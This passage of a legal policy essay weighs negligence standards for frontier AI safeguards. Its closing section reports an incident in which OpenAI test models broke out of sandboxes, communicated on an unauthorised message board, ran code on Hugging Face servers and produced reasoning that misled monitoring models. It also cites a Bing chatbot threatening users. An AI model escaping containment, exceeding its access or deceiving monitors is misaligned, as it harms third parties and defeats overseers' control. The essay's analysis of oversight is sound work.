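Ramakrishnan suggests several remedies that legislatures could adopt. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Officers and directors, who might otherwise lose only their shares and their jobs, could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had employed no such experts.

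Under another of his proposals, a developer liable for a catastrophe could face penalties or extra damages for leaving out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if that precaution might well have prevented the harm. Its directors could be personally liable too. Once the inventor of B ran it on its own model, every comparable developer would have a strong reason to install B. But a company that replaced A with B would lack A, which most of the industry uses, so the safest course would be to run both.

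That result is sensible for two filters, but the cost would grow as other companies invented more. If ten rivals each ran a different filter, and each filter cost $4 million a year to add, a cautious developer would spend $40 million a year, much of it on filters that nobody had tested independently. A legislature could limit the rule to precautions that outsiders had confirmed, or excuse a developer that had tested a rival's filter and documented good reasons to reject it. Excusing such developers would also reward the kind of testing that liability otherwise discourages.

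These remedies depend on finding testers who are both expert and independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the outside testing organisations, and may still own shares in those developers. Developers also give these organisations access to their models voluntarily, so a tester that reports too many failures may lose that access.

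## Which standard should govern frontier AI developers

A legislature setting a standard of care for frontier AI could require state-of-the-art safeguards, require only safeguards that have proven effective, or combine the two. The arguments for using either standard alone rest on mostly true premises, but neither argument fully supports its conclusion.

### The argument for the state of the art

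A supporter of the state-of-the-art standard can argue as follows:

1. If the safeguards on a frontier model fail, the harm may be grave and permanent.
2. Accepted practice lags behind the models and the attacks on them.
3. Developers can adopt new safeguards quickly.
4. The law should therefore demand the best safeguards available.

The possibility of grave harm justifies demanding more safety, but it does not show that the newest safeguard is the safest. A new safeguard may also give a company false confidence. In the earlier example, Safeguard A reduced a model's expected loss from $100 million a year to $20 million. Suppose a company believes the inventor's claim that Safeguard B stops 98 per cent of attacks, and therefore releases a model four times as dangerous, with an expected loss of $400 million a year before safeguards. If the claim is true, B reduces the expected loss to $8 million.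 If B stops only half of all attacks, the expected loss is $200 million, ten times that of the older model with A. A supporter of the state-of-the-art standard can reply that a safeguard should count as the best available only after someone other than its inventor has tested it. That answers the objection, but it also makes proof part of the standard again.

Accepted practice clearly lags, because a filter counts as accepted only after most developers have tried it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. But a rule that requires more than accepted practice gives companies less notice of what they must do. A dozen groups may each claim to have the best filter, and a company choosing among them cannot know which one a judge will prefer years later. Frontier developers have less reason to complain about this than most firms, because they are few and employ many of the people who write the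 research. English courts already expect ordinary factory owners to keep up with developing knowledge. A dated list of approved measures would remove much of the remaining uncertainty, though it could not cover a method that a rival kept secret.

A company with a large safety team can adopt new safeguards quickly, but testing a filter takes weeks of skilled work, which a smaller company may be unable to afford. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. If he is right, rules written for a handful of rich companies will soon cover much smaller ones. Supporters can answer that a small developer's model may do as much damage as a large one's, and that a company unable to afford the safeguards can still limit what its model does.

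Hindsight may also bias judges and juries. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this with a case about flood precautions. Three quarters of the participants who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who judged after a flood thought the decision not to take them was negligent. This bias can affect any standard that a court applies after an injury, but it is worse under a state-of-the-art standard, because a claimant's lawyer can nearly always find a published idea that would have stopped the attack. The court can limit the bias by asking what testers had confirmed by the time the company made its decision.

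### The argument for proven safeguards

The argument for a proven-effective standard has three steps:

1. Companies must be able to know their legal duties in advance.
2. Untested safeguards can fail, and some do harm.
3. The law should therefore bind companies only to safeguards whose effect experience has confirmed.

The Kalkar judges accepted some uncertainty about what the law required, but the case concerned a licence. A nuclear operator learns from the authority whether its precautions are sufficient before it starts the reactor, whereas an American AI developer may learn this from a jury years after an accident. Clear duties are therefore more important in negligence law than in a licensing system.

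New safeguards can also do harm. A filter that blocks every question about nerve agents might refuse a hospital pharmacist who urgently needs to know the dose of an antidote. But the developer can often find such errors by running the new filter alongside the old one without letting it block anything. The risk of using an untested filter is therefore a reason to test it first, and doesn't excuse the developer for ignoring it.

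The conclusion is harder to defend, because almost no AI safeguard may qualify. If experience means use against real attackers, a filter against biological weapons may face only a few capable attackers before the company retires the model. The company might get conclusive evidence only when one of them succeeds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even if the flights had been independent trials with the same risk, nine successes would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 28 per cent. The whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights would have lowered that limit to about 12 per cent.

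A defender of the proven-effective standard can reply that controlled tests and independent replication should count as experience. Many more safeguards would then qualify, including B if two outside laboratories confirmed its results. But a proven-effective standard that accepts tests is close to a state-of-the-art standard that requires them. Supporters of the two standards would still disagree about what a company must do while the evidence is incomplete, and about whether it may release a model when no proven safeguard is good enough. A strict proven-effective standard lets the company release the model with whatever safeguards have been proven while it waits for better evidence.

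### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI law as a whole. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that any "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Governor Newsom argued similarly when he vetoed SB 1047 that year. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

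Casper and colleagues reply that such a high bar leads policymakers to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and companies that would face regulation carry out much of the research. Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's arguments in the 1960s.

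It also accuses five of Bommasani's co-authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, of leaving out their links to industry. A note later added to the article says that some affiliations were missing but does not list them. Readers should know about these interests, but having them does not make the article's argument wrong. Casper and his co-authors themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp.

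Their most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing information.

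Both sides mostly discuss whether a danger is real, but a standard of care also raises the question of whether a remedy works. The distinction between an ingredient ban and a nutrition label is still helpful. Requiring developers to install safeguard B is like the ban, since a wrong choice could make every model less safe. Requiring them to test B and report the results is like the label, and this requirement is more useful when evidence about B is lacking.

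Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for process rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents and hiring outsiders to assess risks. Another goal on the list is to give courts the power to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of similar developers. In February 2025, Casper and his co-authors found no such power in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK or the US. Giving courts this power would change American negligence cases less than this finding suggests, because American juries can already hear what other firms do.

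Requiring companies to document known dangers would change more. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company. If the law requires a record of known dangers, omitting one becomes a violation in itself, which should reduce the advantage of ignorance that Ramakrishnan worries about. Some of that advantage would remain, because a company can still avoid looking for dangers unless the law also requires specific tests.

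Critics say that 15 sets of duties would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and his co-authors answer that large developers have already promised the most expensive measures, and that information leads to stricter rules only if it persuades lawmakers. The point about existing promises is convincing for OpenAI or Google DeepMind but less so for a small company that has promised nothing.

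The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though it did not specify what regulators should do. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts prediction and modelling as evidence alongside observed harm, and favours independent verification of safety claims. Both sides could therefore support a law that requires companies to test promising safeguards, though neither side's argument supports requiring companies to install safeguards nobody has checked.

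### Five ways to combine the standards

Lawmakers could build a mixed standard from five rules, separately or together.

| Rule | Main cost | Who has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proven minimum, plus a duty to test new safeguards and explain the decision | Skilled staff time, some of it spent on filters that turn out to be useless | The company first, then an auditor or court |
| Demands that rise with the severity of the harm | Much more testing for the most dangerous uses | A legislature or agency that ranks the harms |
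| No release without an adequate safeguard | The benefits of the withheld model | An official with the power to block a release |
| Dated public register of safeguards | Constant revision, and clues for attackers | A public body with its own technical staff |
| Rebuttable presumption of care for certified firms | Weaker claims for some victims | Private certifiers under official supervision |

Under the first rule, every developer would have to run the safeguards that testers have confirmed. It would also have to test credible new ones within a fixed time, then adopt each one or record its reasons for rejecting it. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have similarly had to comply with a corporate governance code or explain why they did not. Some give formulaic explanations, so an AI developer's explanation would need to include test results that an auditor could check. The law would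 also have to define a credible safeguard, so that developers would not have to test everything their rivals announce. The definition could perhaps cover safeguards that a comparable developer already uses or a qualified outsider has confirmed.

A requirement that gets stricter with the severity of the harm follows the Kalkar principle that a graver harm must be less likely. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a safeguard meets a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials without a failure. Beyond some point, testers run out of attacks that are different enough to count as separate trials, and the company cannot show that it meets the limit, however good its filter is.

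The law must then either accept weaker proof or refuse permission, as German law does when a necessary precaution for a reactor does not yet exist. Of the five rules, refusal deprives the public of the most, because it loses everything useful the model would have done. Refusal is still practical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company held back some of its own work to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to the level its models required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research tasks would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. But OpenAI set that standard itself and decided when it had met it. A legal rule would need an official with the power to refuse permission and a clear test for when to grant it.

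A public register, like the one proposed for the EU, would help with both notice and hindsight if its entries were dated, because a court could look up what it contained on the day of a release. The body that keeps the register would need a way to settle disputes, and The Future Society suggests that the EU's Scientific Panel give opinions on contested claims. In the United States, even what counts as good evidence has changed with the administration. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Trump administration withdrew a 2021 memorandum on evidence-based decisions and ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. A federal agency might struggle to meet that requirement with attack tests it cannot safely publish.

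Researchers could do part of the work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for the field's best-known conference. The conference has the expertise, but Casper and his co-authors found that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at its 2023 meeting. A panel of researchers would need strict rules on conflicts of interest before it could decide which company's filter the others must match.

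A rebuttable presumption that certified firms were careful adds little when claimants already have to prove carelessness. It would do more if uncertified developers bore the burden of proving that they had been careful, as Bulgaria's tax agency did after hackers stole its data. Developers would then have a strong incentive to get certified, so officials would have to watch closely for lenient certifiers.

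The most defensible combination starts with the proven minimum and the duty to test and explain, because those rules do the least harm if lawmakers have misjudged the technology. The rules should be stricter for more severe harms, and for the gravest they should include the power to stop a release. A register would be good evidence of what a company should have known, but not the only evidence, since an attack can suddenly make an entry obsolete. The presumption can wait until governments have shown that they can supervise certifiers. This combination rests on the judgment that a few months of testing would harm society less than relying on a new filter that fails or an old one that is outdated. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is very unlikely could reasonably require only the proven minimum.

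### Safeguard B under the combined standard

Suppose again that the inventor published Safeguard B on 1 March and the company plans to release its model on 1 June. Another developer already uses B, so B counts as credible and the company has to test it. If testing takes eight weeks, the company will have its results by 26 April.

If B passes, the company should add it to Safeguard A, at least for questions about pathogens. If B stops more attacks but also blocks many chemistry students, the company could leave it out for other questions and record the numbers behind that decision. If B fails, the company keeps A and tells the other developers, who then save eight weeks each. If both filters fail against a new kind of attack, the company has to restrict the model or delay it.

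A company that never tested B would be in breach on 1 June even if nobody had been hurt. If a user later got past A and someone was injured, the injured person could point to the missing test. They would not have to argue that the company should have replaced A with an unconfirmed filter, which the Hand formula would often not require. They would still have to prove causation, which is harder without test results. A legislature could address this by presuming that B would have worked whenever the company failed to run a required test, unless the company proves otherwise.

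The combined standard would work less well if B took five months to test, because holding back every release until all pending tests were complete would stop most releases. The company should be free to release the model with A in place and finish testing B afterwards if the potential harms are ordinary, but for the gravest harms it should do so only if A is adequate by itself.

### A developer that cannot afford B

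Most of the cost of testing a filter is fixed. If testing and running B costs $2 million a year, a developer with 50 million users pays 4 cents per user, while one with 100,000 pays $20. A uniform duty could therefore drive small companies out of the market and leave the largest ones with less competition.

The Hand formula already gives small companies some relief. Suppose fraud committed with a model causes $1 of damage per user each year, and B would halve that damage. B would save the large company's users $25 million a year, well above its $2 million cost, but it would save only $50,000 at the small company. A small company with few users needs no special exemption, because it causes less of this kind of harm.

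If one user can cause a catastrophe, the standard should depend on what the model can do, whatever the size of the company. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen can choose among all the models capable enough to provide it, and has reason to choose the least protected one. A lower standard for small developers would attract the users whom large developers' filters keep out. California's SB 53 instead makes its main duties depend partly on a company's revenue.

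A company that cannot afford B has other ways to meet a severe standard. It could license a filter, offer its model through a larger provider that already runs one, or switch off the dangerous functions for customers it has not verified. A public institute could also test B once and share the results with everyone, which would spread the fixed cost. If none of this is possible, the company should not release the model. This is harsh on the company, but otherwise people who never dealt with it would bear a risk that it could not afford to reduce.

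A developer that publishes its model's weights has a harder problem, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. Ball acknowledges that such developers often cannot monitor use either. In 2025 he thought the benefits of the most capable open models probably still outweighed their added risks, but that this could change. Under a standard that gets stricter as the possible harm gets more severe, a small company could keep publishing weights until its models became capable of the gravest harms. After that, it would need a safeguard that still works after the weights are published, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

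### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the intrusion.

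OpenAI had taken some precautions. It ran the models in sandboxes, which it had tested and validated, and restricted their internet access. When it first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated". Its security team also had tools that raised alerts about suspicious activity.

Other safeguards were switched off or missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran without the classifiers and automatic reviews that protect its public products. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which it used on many large training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not monitor the system it used to evaluate models by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of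 control*.

OpenAI had received warnings too. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of activity, and the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after an outage. It fixed the problems it had found and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July.

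A claimant could make a case from these facts without a state-of-the-art standard. OpenAI can reasonably defend switching off the classifiers, because a test of a model's full ability to attack cannot use a filter that blocks attacks. Its failure to use the monitors is harder to excuse, because they observe a model without stopping it. OpenAI could probably have used them without spoiling the measurement, unless the models behaved differently because they expected to be watched. It owned the monitors, had experience with them and was already using them on less dangerous work. Its position resembles that of the tugs' owner, or of the doctors who gave an eye test only to patients over 40.

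OpenAI's best argument is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that OpenAI's first account described the event as neither negligence nor a badly configured sandbox. But the general danger was already known. According to The Decoder, an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could patch every weakness a model might find. In the German airbag judgment, the court treated knowledge of a general danger as enough to defeat the development-risk defence. By the same reasoning, a company that knows sandboxes sometimes fail needs a second precaution for when one does.

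OpenAI's own words may also matter in court. According to Axios, its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. The company's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". A claimant would quote the summary as an admission. OpenAI would stress "hindsight", and a fair court would have to ask what the on-call staff could have understood on 27 June.

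Causation is less certain than breach of duty. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the staff who received an alert in June let the test continue, so the claimant would have to show that a clearer warning would have led them to stop it. Patrick Bolitho's family faced the same difficulty over the doctor who never came. The monitors may also be less reliable than OpenAI's estimate suggests. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that when METR used AI models to analyse the agents' transcripts, the agents' reasoning often misled those models.

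Negligence law would at least give Hugging Face a possible claim. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in. Product liability would fit badly because OpenAI never sold the research model. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* would avoid the argument about care by treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which is so dangerous that American law applies strict liability to it. Strict liability would make compensation simpler, but a regulator would still have to decide which precautions to require before the next test.

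The combined standard would have required more than OpenAI did, provided it covered internal testing. A rule that covered only releases would have missed this case. The proven minimum would include isolation, monitoring, and a named person with the authority to stop a test. The duty to explain would have required OpenAI to write down why it left its monitors off the tests where the models were most dangerous, and somebody might have noticed the gap while writing. The standard would also have required stronger containment because the tests involved unrestricted attack tools. After the warnings in May and June, a rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards would have applied to the test itself.

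OpenAI has since adopted much of this. It now requires that the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they are trained or evaluated with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. A regulator could use these rules as a first draft of an industry minimum, but it should give them an expiry date because OpenAI reported in September that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

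The developer should also have an independent party check that its monitors work. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident, but OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to a single week of activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the safeguards' effectiveness was outside the scope and that the investigators did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report. The evidence that monitoring would have raised the alarm in time therefore comes from the company that built the monitors, as does the evidence for Safeguard B. To test this evidence, investigators would need the records of internal tests from May onwards, on terms that the developer does not set.
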